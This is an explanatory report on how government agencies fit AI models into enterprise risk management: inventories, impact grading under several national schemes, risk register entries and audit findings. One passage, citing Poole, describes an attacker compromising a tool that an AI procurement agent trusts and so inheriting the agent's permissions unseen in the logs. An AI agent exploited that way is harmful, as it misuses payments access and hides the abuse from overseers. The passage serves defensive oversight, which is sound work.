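# Governing the risk of AI models in government operational decisions

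## AI models, operational decisions and how agencies manage risk

Government agencies use AI models in their daily work. Tax offices score returns to choose which ones to audit, welfare agencies flag claims that look wrong, and flood agencies forecast river levels so that a duty officer knows when to send a warning. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) lists uses that the UK's public spending auditors have seen in practice or under discussion, including spotting anomalies in claims and invoices, reading CCTV images of road traffic, picking out health, tax or social security cases that need further checks, and sorting incoming letters. A bad output can lose someone money or, if it is a flood forecast, put lives at risk. Agencies already have a general method for managing risk, called enterprise risk management, which predates most of these models.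 Whether it can also cover the models depends on which decisions they affect and how the agency uses their outputs.

### Operational decisions

An operational decision is one that an agency makes in its daily work, such as paying a claim, auditing a company or sending an ambulance. A policy decision sets the terms on which staff make operational ones, such as the rate of a benefit, the size of a fine or the number of ambulances. Models blur this distinction. For example, a model might score every tax return between 0 and 1, and the system might send all returns above 0.8 to an auditor. That threshold determines how many taxpayers face an audit and how many errors go unexamined, even though it looks like a technical setting and a data scientist may have picked it.

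Many operational decisions concern a particular person or business, such as whether to approve a payment, conduct an audit or issue a fine. The person or business affected can usually ask for reasons, complain or appeal, so wrong refusals tend to come to light. Most wrong approvals go unnoticed because the recipients rarely complain.

Other operational decisions concern physical operations, such as when to issue a flood warning, which bridge to inspect or where to send a fire crew. They often involve no named party and allow no appeal, and staff may have only minutes to reconsider them. Some mistakes, such as a needless flood warning, are obvious by the next morning, but it may take years for anyone to discover that inspectors wrongly skipped a bridge. A decision can also belong to both kinds. Choosing a restaurant for a hygiene inspection determines where an inspector goes, but it also burdens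 a business whose owner may want to know why it was chosen.

### What counts as an AI model

Many governments have borrowed their definition of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt once in use. Member countries approved this wording in November 2023, and OECD (2024) explains it in a memorandum.

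An AI model is a program that infers from data how to produce a score, forecast, classification, recommendation or text, rather than only applying rules written by people. In a rule-based system, people write the instructions, such as "if income is above a given figure, refuse the claim". With an AI model, developers supply past cases and an algorithm works out which features go with which results.

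The line between AI and other software is hard to draw. Statisticians were fitting regressions, which learn a weight for each feature from past cases, long before anyone sold them as AI. *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021) lists regressions among the common machine-learning models, along with decision trees and clustering. This is correct by the test of inference, because the weights come from data. In practice, regressions differ from newer models in degree, because an auditor can read a regression with ten weights on one page but nobody can read a neural network with millions of them. The OECD also counts "knowledge-based approaches" as AI, which includes some systems that reason from rules written by experts. Many working systems combine both approaches, for example by applying a handwritten rule to a learned score.

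An agency that relies on the "AI" label to decide which models need oversight will therefore miss some, typically older ones such as a regression used to select audits for fifteen years. It would do better to ask whether data shaped any part of the program's behaviour, and what actions result from the output. HM Treasury's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's general guidance on risk, states that specialist staff should be responsible for developing, using and quality-assuring every business-critical analytical model, whether or not it uses AI.

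### What the agency does with an output

A model's output can be information, a ranking, a recommendation or a decision. Information, such as a summary of a long letter, adds to what a person knows without pointing to an action. A ranking puts cases in order, and staff work down the list. A recommendation proposes an action in a particular case, such as refusing a claim or sending two crews. A decision takes effect by itself, as when a passport gate matches a face to a photograph and opens.

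The roles are harder to separate in practice. If a model ranks 10,000 claims by suspicion and the agency has staff to examine 500, people decide those 500, but the ranking in effect determines that the other 9,500 pass unchecked. One model can also play several roles. A river forecast is information when a duty officer reads it, but it becomes a decision if software texts everyone in a valley whenever the forecast passes a threshold. Most public-sector rules therefore make the use case the unit of assessment, meaning one or more models used for one purpose in one setting.

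With a human in the loop, a model's output has no effect until a person acts on it. With a human on the loop, the output takes effect unless a person monitoring it intervenes. The second arrangement takes less staff time because a person doesn't have to act on every case, but it works only if the person monitoring is alert and has time to intervene before harm occurs. For example, a border officer can call a traveller back after a gate opens, but an agency can't recall a flood warning after sending it. In the example of the 10,000 claims, there is a human in the loop for the top 500 and no human in or on the loop for the rest.

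AI agents, which carry out a series of actions across several systems, extend the fourth role. Poole (2026), deputy chief executive of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, told audit committee chairs to ask what authority an agency has delegated to such a system, how it limits that authority, and whether it could reconstruct events after a challenge. Poole's example is a procurement agent with access to contracts and payments. An attacker who compromises a lesser tool that the agent trusts may inherit the agent's permissions, and the log will show only permitted actions by a trusted identity.

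### Enterprise risk management

Most official guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The US Chief Financial Officers Council and Performance Improvement Council's *Playbook* (2022) describes enterprise risk management as treating an agency's significant risks as an interrelated portfolio, rather than having each unit look only at its own. For example, two offices that use the same telephone supplier might each rate its failure as a moderate problem, without seeing that it would disable the flood gauges and the emergency call centre at the same time.

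Agencies draw the method from a handful of general standards:

- ISO 31000:2018, from the International Organization for Standardization, gives guidelines for any type of risk in any sector. ISO is preparing a third edition to replace it, and the comment period on ISO's committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.
- COSO, a body that five US accounting, finance and audit associations sponsor, publishes a framework of five components and twenty principles, which dates from 2017.
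- The Australian Department of Finance's *Commonwealth Risk Management Policy* has nine elements and binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, a class that includes the departments of state. The policy dates from 2023, according to the Department of Finance's *Implementing the Commonwealth Risk Management Policy (RMG 211)*, a voluntary guide.
- The UK's Orange Book, last updated in June 2025, has five main principles, and each public body must either comply with them or explain publicly why it departs from them. The book still refers readers to a separate note on risk appetite, but the Treasury has deleted that note from the web page for HM Treasury's *Orange Book* as out of date.
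- US Circular A-123, which the White House budget office reissued in March 2026 as OMB (2026), requires federal agencies to maintain internal controls, assess their risks and report every year.

The American text has changed more than the others. OPM's *Enterprise Risk Management*, the federal personnel office's internal policy, cites an earlier version of the circular that required agencies to build an enterprise risk management capability. The 2026 version drops "enterprise risk management" from its title and mentions it only under "best practices", saying it "can be a valuable tool". US agencies must still assess risk and keep controls, but the circular no longer requires them to have an enterprise framework into which AI models could fit.

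The method is a cycle. A hypothetical agency, for example, warns towns of floods using river gauges, charts and a duty officer, without AI. Its objective is to warn residents at least two hours before the water arrives.

The agency begins by identifying what could stop it from meeting its objective. The Orange Book splits a risk into cause, event and consequence. For example, debris damages a gauge (cause), readings stop reaching the duty officer during a storm (event), and residents leave too late (consequence). The Orange Book warns against recording only the consequence ("people drown") or just restating the objective as a failure ("we fail to warn in time"), because neither identifies what to fix.

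Staff then rate how likely the event is and how bad its consequences would be, often as low, medium or high on a grid. HM Treasury wants the consequence rated at the worst credible outcome, so the flood agency bases its rating on residents being trapped rather than on carpets getting wet. These ratings are largely judgement, especially for rare events, and the grid can make them look more certain than they are.

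An agency compares each risk rating with a limit. Risk appetite is the amount of risk the agency is willing to take in general. For example, it might accept many false alarms but very little danger to life. Risk tolerance is the limit for one particular risk, such as allowing no more than one warning in fifty to miss the two-hour mark. In OMB's process, agencies set these limits first, before listing risks, which makes it harder to choose limits to fit the results.

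The next step is to assign ownership. The Australian policy separates the risk owner, who is responsible for monitoring and escalating the risk, from control owners, who keep particular safeguards working, and treatment owners, who add missing safeguards. A control is a standing measure that makes a risk less likely or less harmful. Sturdier housing for the gauge prevents the failure, an alarm that sounds when readings stop detects it, and a procedure for sending someone to look at the river corrects it.

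After listing the controls, the agency rates the risk again. The residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working, and if it exceeds the tolerance, the agency has to treat it. The agency can stop the activity, share the risk with another body, add or improve controls, or knowingly accept the remaining risk. An agency with a legal duty to warn people can rarely stop the activity. The second rating is the easiest step to get wrong, because it is based on the assumption that the controls work. The Department of Finance therefore requires periodic reviews of the controls' effectiveness and expects each control's owner to report regularly on testing.

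Finally, the agency records the result in a risk register, reports it upwards and starts the cycle again. UK boards agree on triggers for telling them quickly about serious problems. US agencies must report their worst control failures, known as material weaknesses, to OMB and Congress.

### The three lines model

The Orange Book divides this work among three groups, or lines. The first line is the managers who run the service. Their activities create the risks, so they own them and operate the controls day to day. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who provide expertise, monitor the first line's work and check that it meets the agency's standards. The third line is internal audit, which independently evaluates the work of the other two. The board and senior management are not part of the three lines but rely on their reports. External auditors, such as the National Audit Office,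 are outside the organisation.

In a benefits agency, the head of claims processing would be in the first line and the central risk team in the second. The data scientists who build a fraud model are harder to place. Building it is first-line work, but they may also be the only people in the agency who can judge whether it performs well. If the agency relies on them for both, it has no independent check. Poole argues that oversight of AI has to follow the work itself, from the source of the data through the point of judgement to the place where the system acts, and can no longer just follow the organisation chart.

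### What AI models add

If the flood agency replaces its charts with a model trained on thirty years of rainfall and river records, the cycle still applies, but some of its assumptions become less reliable.

Different people tend to make different mistakes. If one of 100 caseworkers misreads a rule, and each handles 1,000 claims a year, the mistake affects 1,000 claims. A model that makes the same mistake repeats it in all 100,000. Poole warns that correcting wrong or unfair decisions at that scale can cost far more than building the system did. Conventional software also repeats a badly coded rule in every case, but an investigator can at least find the faulty line of code and correct it.

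A learned model may have no single line of code that explains a decision. Calagna and colleagues list the inability to understand or explain outputs as an AI risk, and it affects agencies as well as claimants who want reasons. OMB tells agencies to trace each control deficiency to its root cause. If the cause is spread over millions of learned weights, an agency may find out which cases went wrong but not why.

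A model's performance can also decline because the world or the data has changed since developers built it, which is called drift. Calagna and colleagues give the example of models that predict electricity consumption, which need updating as households install solar panels. The flood agency's model might drift after a new housing estate is built, because the estate's roofs and roads send rain into the river faster than anything in the thirty years of records. The likelihood in the risk register would then be wrong even though nobody had changed the model. As Poole says, a check before launch will not be enough.

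Suppliers are another source of risk. The National Audit Office notes that vendors now routinely build AI into ordinary software as a background function and that users do not always notice, so an agency can acquire a model without deciding to. A vendor may also update a model after the agency has tested it. The auditors point to an imbalance of expertise between large technology companies and the officials who buy from them. An agency can share some of the risk with a vendor by contract, but OMB and Poole both insist that the agency remains responsible.

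The last addition concerns staff. The National Audit Office warns of overreliance on automated systems and loss of institutional knowledge. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, matters to the risk cycle because human review is so often a listed control. An agency might record a high risk as a low residual risk because an officer checks every forecast. If the officer nearly always accepts the model's forecast, the low rating is wrong. An officer who has not read a river chart for five years will also struggle to notice a bad forecast, or to take over when the agency has to switch the model off.

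## Finding the models in use and grading them by impact

An agency can control only the models it knows about, and it can't control them all equally closely. Most public-sector rules therefore begin with an inventory of the agency's use cases and an impact tier for each one. The tier reflects how much harm the use could do and determines how much testing, review and monitoring follow. If a benefits agency leaves its fraud model off the inventory, nobody will think to test it, and if staff include the model but grade it as harmless, they will test it too lightly.

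### What an inventory entry should hold

Australian federal teams that propose a use of AI follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which covers much of the information an inventory needs. Teams give the use a plain name and a reference number, describe it without jargon, and state the type of technology and who may be affected. They also outline alternatives that don't use AI, which may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. The agency suggests naming the people who chose the system, who act on its outputs, who monitor it and who can stop it in an emergency.

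An inventory entry can be shorter than a full assessment. For the model that ranks 10,000 benefit claims so that officers can check the top 500 before payment, a useful entry would hold:

- the purpose of the model and the decision that its output affects
- what staff do with the output, including the cut-off and the number of cases they examine
- the use case owner, who answers for the use throughout its life
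- the supplier, the model's version and the date of the last change
- the data that developers used to build it, and the data it reads each day
- every other team or system that receives the scores
- the impact tier, the reasons for it, who approved it and when someone will look at it again

The cut-off and the list of recipients are easy to leave out, because neither is part of the model. But raising the number of checks from 500 to 2,000 changes how many people wait for their money, and a new recipient may use the scores for something the developers never tested.

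Someone also has to find the models. To avoid arguments over definitions, the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) suggests practical triggers, such as a team finding that its project uses AI, a vendor describing its product as AI, or the public believing that AI is involved. These triggers work well for a new chatbot but badly for an old regression that everyone calls "the scoring spreadsheet", so a central team should also check contracts, software licences and any process that sorts or scores cases.

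Governments deliberately leave some AI off the list. Under the NSW Government's *AI Assurance Framework* (2022), agencies in New South Wales did not have to assess widely available commercial products that they used as intended and had not customised, such as satnavs and smoke detectors. Australia's federal rules exclude incidental uses such as grammar checkers. Some exemption is sensible, because a register full of spellcheckers would be useless, but only while staff use the product for its ordinary purpose. A caseworker who asks the assistant in a word processor whether a claimant's letter sounds honest is using an exempt product to detect fraud.

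### How governments grade a use

The United States grades government uses of AI as either high-impact or not. The rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which took effect on 3 April 2025. Executive agencies, including independent regulators, must follow it, but it does not cover AI in national security systems. Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services must list their AI use cases at least once a year and publish a version of the list.

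A use is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person checks the output. OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision or action. The categories include medical diagnosis, safety-critical traffic control, decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, and detecting fraud against government services. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency then publishes a summary of the reasons, and the chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time.

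The European Union also works from a list. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the only legislation among the instruments described here, and it binds companies as well as public bodies. An annex names high-risk uses in eight areas, including policing, migration, education and access to essential public benefits. A listed system isn't classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a later assessment. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. An amendment, described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

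In Canada, most federal departments must follow the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. It covers technology that makes, or helps officials make, an administrative decision about a client, and grades the impact on four levels. Level I effects are slight, brief and reversible; Level II effects are moderate and probably reversible; Level III effects are serious and hard to reverse; and Level IV effects are very serious and permanent.

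A Canadian team finds its level by filling in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers produce a raw score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. If the team earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool cuts the raw score by 15%. Final scores up to 25% fall in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III and above that in Level IV. A raw score of 55% would mean Level III, but the mitigation cut would lower it to about 47%, which is Level II. The cut rewards teams for good safeguards, but it also combines the harm a use could do with the harm that remains after controls, which risk managers usually rate separately.

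Australia's federal method is closer to ordinary risk management. Version 2.0 of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. Its requirements are mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, with some exceptions for defence and intelligence. The team first decides whether its use is in scope, which it is if any one of five criteria applies:

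- use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm
- the AI will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public may interact directly with the AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
- the AI is designed to use personal, sensitive or security-classified data
- the Digital Transformation Agency has deemed the use to be of elevated risk

The team then rates the likelihood and consequence of several kinds of harm and reads the risk rating off a grid. These ratings are inherent, meaning they assume only the agency's standard controls are in place. Higher-risk uses need a full impact assessment during design. According to the APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, a summary for public servants, agencies must also share their register of in-scope uses with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months and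 report high-risk uses to it.

The National framework of June 2024 is looser. Australia's federal, state and territory governments wrote it together as a set of principles, and it has no tiers of its own. Each government decides how to apply the principles, and New South Wales does not make the framework mandatory.

New South Wales had its own compulsory scheme by 2022 and announced a redesign in February 2026. Staff used to write "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", as GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* (2026) calls them. They now answer 16 questions, and their answers automatically generate a risk level and a set of mandatory actions, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. The state's Office for AI says this cuts the work from days to under half an hour. In its example, a public chatbot that helps people apply for services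 is rated high risk because it may collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must then complete privacy, legal and cybersecurity reviews and send the project to an AI Review Committee.

An operational policy followed in July 2026, and a government circular requires state agencies to comply with it. Agencies must register every use case on the framework's platform and refer high-risk and critical-risk ones to the committee, according to techpartner.news' *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*.

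The UK does not assign tiers. The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) gives civil servants ten principles as guidance, without legal force. Government policy requires central departments and some public bodies that deliver services to follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021. They must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly. This test determines what people can read about a tool, but the department must work out how tightly to control it.

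### One model under five schemes

The model that ranks 10,000 benefit claims is treated differently in each place. Suppose it scores claims using age, address and past claims, officers check the top 500, and each check delays payment by three weeks. Officers make every final decision.

| Scheme | Likely grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Presumed high-impact | An official finds in writing that the ranking is not a principal basis for any significant decision or action |
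| European Union | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | A finding that choosing claims to check is not evaluating eligibility for a benefit |
| Canada | Probably Level II or III | How hard it is to undo a wrongly delayed or refused payment, and the mitigation score |
| Australia (federal) | In scope, with a rating that depends on the team's judgement | The likelihood and consequence that the team assigns |
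| United Kingdom | No grade, but a public record | A finding that the ranking does not significantly influence decisions |

The American and European schemes first classify a model by its purpose. Detecting benefit fraud is on OMB's list, so the agency must explain why this model is different. The EU annex covers evaluating eligibility for benefits and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. An agency could argue that a ranking does none of these, since an officer evaluates eligibility. If that argument fails, the exception for preparatory work is unlikely to help, because it excludes profiling, and scoring claimants on their personal characteristics is almost certainly profiling.

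In Canada the grade depends more on how long the harm lasts. A three-week delay is temporary, which suggests Level II. But a claimant with no savings could miss the rent and lose their home, and a team that gave weight to that risk could reach Level III. In Australia the model is clearly in scope because it uses personal data, but its rating is much less certain. One team might consider only the checks, which sound minor, while another might consider what happens to people who wait.

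All five schemes leave the team to decide whether the relevant harm is a wrong refusal or the experience of being checked. An agency should record both harms. Wrong refusals pass through an officer and can go to appeal, but claimants have no obvious way to appeal a delay that has already happened.

### Hard cases for a tier

The benefits model only ranks files, but in effect it clears the 9,500 claims below the cut-off. Staff who build such a model often say that it doesn't decide anything. OMB counts a risk as arising from AI even if the model only informs a decision, or if it "silently declines to take an action" and nobody notices that a decision took place.

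Seatbelt cameras in New South Wales are an example of a filter with strong human review. The NSW Audit Office's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) describes how an AI system scans photographs from more than 100 million trips and picks out possible offences. At least three people review each potential offence before anyone receives a penalty, and drivers can ask for a review or go to court. No person sees most of the images. The project was still among the first to go before the state's AI Review Committee, which was appropriate because reviewers can reject a false accusation but can't find an offence that the system missed.

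Officers may miss unfairness in how a model selects cases. If a benefits model sends claims from one neighbourhood for checking five times as often as similar claims from elsewhere, each check may look reasonable to the officer doing it. The pattern shows up only when someone compares the selected claims with the rest. A ranking model's tier should therefore reflect the consequences of being selected or passed over, even if officers make all the final decisions.

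A low-impact model can become a high-impact one when someone reuses its output. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort incoming letters by topic and urgency so that staff can answer them faster. A mistake means a late reply, so the agency puts this use in a low impact tier. A year later, the fraud team finds the urgency scores in a shared database and adds them to its own model, because it believes people making false claims write more urgent letters. The sorting model hasn't changed, but its scores may now lead to an investigation of a claimant who wrote urgently out of desperation.

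Under grading by use, the fraud team has created a new use case and must grade it separately. OMB treats a change of context or purpose as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. The Digital Transformation Agency tells teams to revise their answers when data sources, functions or user groups change. Both rules work only if someone notices the change. The owner of the letter sorter may not know that the fraud team is reading the scores, and the fraud team may think of them as ordinary data. Access controls on the database would help, as would an inventory field listing everyone who receives the scores. The problem is likely to grow in the United States, where OMB tells agencies to share their custom-built models across government.

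The owners of an old regression model that selects tax returns for audit may never think to register it, because nobody calls it AI, and governments disagree on whether they have to. OMB says that no system is too simple to count and excludes only systems that follow human-written rules or exactly repeat an observed practice. The regression is AI under that test, even if its weights are copied into a spreadsheet. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), however, place some long-established uses of linear and logistic regression outside the AI Act.

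Canada largely avoids the question by covering automated decision systems of any kind, including regressions and sets of handwritten rules. This approach is better for an inventory because a claimant wrongly flagged by a points table suffers the same delay whether an expert or an algorithm chose the points. It makes the list longer, since many agencies have hundreds of handwritten rules in their payment software, but a quick first grading can clear most of them.

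### Why grade the use, and who does the grading

The same language model can summarise meeting minutes or draft letters refusing asylum, so a single grade for the model would be too strict for the minutes or too lax for the letters. Grading each use separately lets an agency concentrate its few specialists on the uses that could do most harm, which is why the National framework recommends assessing case by case. Grading by use also draws on people who know the service, since a vendor can describe a model's error rate but only the benefits agency knows how long a flagged claimant waits.

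The disadvantage is that the people who know the service usually want the project to go ahead, and a higher tier means more documents, more reviews and a later launch. In Australia, the officer who completes the assessment can be a project officer from the business area that will use the AI. The Digital Transformation Agency asks assessors to be "objective and honest" and warns that underestimating risk could lead to inadequate controls. But a team under pressure to launch can ignore this advice without lying, by choosing "unlikely" over "possible" on the grid.

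An outsider would have to examine the uses themselves, not just count the grades, to know whether teams are doing this. For example, FedScoop reported that the US Treasury had graded only one of at least 16 IT uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, as high-impact. That might be correct, since many IT tools play no part in a taxpayer's case.

Governments have tried several ways to make self-grading harder to game. New South Wales automatically converts an agency's answers to 16 questions into a grade, so the agency can't disregard its answers when grading a model. This should make grades more consistent between agencies. But staff still supply the answers, and Digital NSW still calls the framework a self-assessment in *Artificial intelligence*. A team that wrongly answers "no" when asked whether its model affects access to a service will still get a low grade.

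Under the American presumption, by contrast, the default grade is high and someone has to sign a document to lower it. IRS policy also provides for a review that can override these decisions. Publishing the reasons lets journalists and claimants' lawyers challenge them. The phrase "principal basis" weakens the presumption, because a team that describes its ranking as one input among many may conclude that the presumption never applied and that it has nothing to rebut or publish.

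Agencies can also have someone else check the grade. Australia requires an approving officer as well as an assessing officer, and OMB requires an independent reviewer within the agency to check the impact assessment of a high-impact use. Because the OMB review covers only uses already graded high-impact, it will not catch a use that a team has wrongly graded low. An agency could fill this gap cheaply by having its central risk team regrade a random sample of low-tier uses each year. It could then estimate how common misgrading is from how often the two sets of grades differed.

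The presumption is probably the most useful of these devices, because it applies before anyone has judged likelihood. It works best alongside a random check, but neither helps with a model that is missing from the inventory.

### How complete inventories are

The best recent Australian evidence comes from the NSW Audit Office, which examined ten state agencies in 2026. It chose agencies with the highest use of AI or the most to gain from it, so the results may not represent smaller ones. All ten had an AI register. Six recorded all the AI they used, but the other four recorded only uses they had assessed under the state's framework, so their registers can't show which uses were never assessed. The auditors also pointed to the risks of unapproved tools and of suppliers using AI on an agency's behalf.

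The auditors then looked at 15 projects and found that agencies had applied the framework to 13. The other two had started before the framework existed, but agencies still needed to assess them because the current rules cover a system's whole life. Four projects had no cybersecurity risk assessment. The auditors recommended that, by 30 June 2027, agencies assess all AI solutions that require it.

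Other findings help to explain the gaps. All ten agencies had considered who should be accountable for AI, and eight had considered training, but only five had reviewed their risk management framework for AI and only one had considered AI in procurement. An agency that doesn't ask about AI when it buys or renews software will keep acquiring models without listing them. The audit took place under the old state policy, and the Office for AI told the auditors that the July 2026 policy would improve some of these matters. Compulsory registration of every use should at least stop agencies from listing only assessed uses.

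*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the GAO, which audits for Congress, counted 126 active AI use cases in the US tax agency's inventory in June 2025. Of these, 65 were not made public because they were too sensitive or were exempt research and development. The remaining 61, slightly under half, match the number FedScoop found for the agency in the Treasury's public inventory.

The internal list was incomplete too. GAO found that more than a quarter of its entries lacked information about benefits, and that it left out contracted AI tools for building criminal cases. Leaving out these tools is a serious omission because an agency should carefully grade any tool that helps build a criminal case.

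The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, an independent watchdog for the tax agency, published its own report on 28 September 2026. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that one of five cases had documents setting out the testing processes and procedures, while the other four had no testing documents. Managers said that staff had checked whether the data was suitable, but that documenting or standardising the checks had not been a priority. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, and missing documents don't prove that the tests never happened. Without documents, though, nobody can repeat the tests or confirm the results after the staff who ran them have left.

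The inspectors recommended standard procedures for judging data quality, and the agency said it had already put them in place. It also promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact uses already in operation. OMB had given agencies 365 days from April 2025 to document that they had carried out its minimum practices, which include these assessments, so the promised date was about seven months late. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency had put AI to "hundreds of uses" and had not yet assessed the risks of some. Either the number had risen quickly since GAO's count of 126 or the inspectors counted differently.

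Neither the Australian nor the American audit shows how many models are missing altogether, because auditors who start from an agency's own list will mostly find faults in its entries. The missing criminal-case tools came from contractors, so auditors could compare the inventory with the agency's contracts. An agency could do the same each year, and also check its software renewals and the programs that feed its case-management system.

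## Putting AI models into the enterprise risk register

Specialists can work from a long inventory of models, but an agency's executives mostly work from the much shorter enterprise risk register. The *Australian Taxation Office corporate plan 2025–26* (2025) lists twelve enterprise risks for the whole of Australia's federal tax agency. The agency had 43 AI models of its own in production in May 2024, so most of them could never have their own entry. Executives will hear about a faulty model only if someone describes its risk, measures it against a limit and reports the result to them.

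### Writing the entry

Suppose a benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year, each from a different person. A model recommends paying, reducing or refusing each claim, and an officer then decides. The agency re-examines a random sample of claims and finds that 2% of the model's recommendations were wrong, and that officers accepted 60% of the wrong ones. For simplicity, all the errors go against the claimant.

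A useful entry in the risk register includes a specific cause, event and consequence. For example, developers built a benefits model from claims that predate a change in the rules on part-time earnings (cause). The model therefore recommends cutting payments to some people who qualify for the full amount, and officers accept the recommendation (event). Those people fall behind on their rent (consequence). An entry such as "the AI may be inaccurate" is too vague to show anyone what to fix.

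The inherent risk is that 4,000 people a year, or 2% of the 200,000 claimants, would get a wrong decision if every recommendation took effect unchecked. The main control, the officers' check, catches 40% of the wrong recommendations, which leaves a residual risk of 2,400 people a year, above the agency's tolerance of 500.

On a low-medium-high grid, the officers' check might well have lowered the rating from high to low, but the count shows that the check catches fewer than half of the errors.

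The number of people harmed is the number of decisions, times the error rate, times the share of errors that nobody notices:

200,000 × 2% × 60% = 2,400

To bring the result down to 500, the product of the two percentages must fall from 1.2% to 0.25%. If officers go on missing 60% of errors, the model's error rate has to fall to about 0.42%. If the error rate stays at 2%, the unnoticed share has to fall to 12.5%, so officers must catch seven wrong recommendations in eight instead of two in five. Either would be a big improvement, so the agency will probably need some of both. Halving both percentages would still leave 600 people, but an error rate of 1% with an unnoticed share of 25% would just meet the limit.

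The agency could also use the model on fewer claims. At the current rates, it could process about 41,700 a year this way before reaching 500 wrong decisions. But officers also make mistakes without the model, so the agency would need to know their unaided error rate before counting this as an improvement.

The finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The model's training data predates a change in the rules on part-time earnings |
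| Event | The model recommends cutting or refusing valid claims, and officers accept |
| Consequence | People lose income that the law entitles them to |
| Inherent risk | 4,000 people a year |
| Control | An officer decides every claim |
| Residual risk | 2,400 people a year |
| Tolerance | 500 people a year |
| Treatment | Retrain the model on recent claims, and have a second officer check every cut or refusal |
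| Treatment owner and date | Head of claims processing, 30 June 2027 |
| Trigger for escalation | Six or more unnoticed errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 claims |

If the agency's estimate of 2,400 unnoticed errors a year comes from finding 24 in a sample of 2,000 claims, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,500 to 3,600. That whole range is above the tolerance of 500, so the agency should act without waiting for a bigger sample. It will need more evidence to show that the treatment has worked, because at the tolerance a sample of 2,000 would contain about five unnoticed errors, and chance alone could easily make that two or eight.

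The trigger in the last row balances missed problems against false alarms. A monthly sample of 1,000 claims would contain an average of two or three unnoticed errors if the model were exactly at its tolerance, and twelve at the current rate. With a trigger of six, staff would detect the current problem in about 98% of months, but would raise a false alarm about once every two years for a model exactly at its tolerance. A lower trigger would reveal a decline sooner but produce more false alarms.

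Until the treatment works, the agency is knowingly running a model at almost five times its limit. A senior official should decide whether to accept that temporarily, restrict the model or stop using it. The entry should record that official's name and the date any acceptance ends, so that the model does not stay above tolerance indefinitely.

### Combining many models into one enterprise risk

Executives can't read an entry for every model, so someone has to combine the entries. Counts of people affected can be added together if every use case owner counts the same thing, but risk matrix ratings can't, because three medium risks might together be medium or very high.

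Suppose the benefits agency has six models, each of which leads to 400 wrong decisions a year against a tolerance of 500. All six owners correctly report that they are within tolerance, but the total is 2,400. The agency therefore needs a separate limit for the total, perhaps 1,500, and someone in the central risk team to add up the figures. Otherwise, it could keep adding models that are each within tolerance without noticing the combined harm.

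The total can also hide a problem with a single model. If five of the models harmed nobody and the sixth harmed 1,400 people, the agency would still be within its limit of 1,500. The central team should therefore report any model that exceeds its own tolerance, whatever the total.

Models can also fail together. If four of the six read the same feed of income data, a fault in that feed would affect all four in the same week, and last year's totals would not reveal this risk. The feed needs its own entry in the register, with an owner who can fix it. Errors from different models may also affect the same people. A claimant with an out-of-date address might face an identity check, a fraud check and a demand for repayment, each triggered by a different model and minor on its own.

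### Risks that two agencies share

Agencies often pass data and scores to one another, and the same error can matter much more to the recipient. Suppose a tax agency estimates people's incomes and gets 1% of the estimates wrong. It uses the estimates to choose returns for audit, where a bad one wastes an auditor's afternoon. It also sends them to a benefits agency, which uses them to set payments for 300,000 people, so 3,000 people receive the wrong amount. The tax agency records a small risk, and the benefits agency may record none because it assumes that the tax agency has checked the figures.

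A written agreement can close this gap. It should name one agency to lead on the shared risk, while each agency keeps its own entry for the harm its decisions could cause. The supplying agency should state the estimates' error rate and the purpose it tested them for, and give notice before it changes the model. The receiving agency should report the errors it finds. The agreement should also settle in advance who can stop the feed and who will contact the people affected, because both questions are hard to settle during a failure.

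### The audit of the Australian Taxation Office

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* examines how one large agency handled these steps. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits federal bodies for Parliament, presented the report on 24 February 2025. The auditors focused on the two years to June 2024 and looked closely at 14 recently deployed models. They called the tax office's AI governance arrangements "partly effective".

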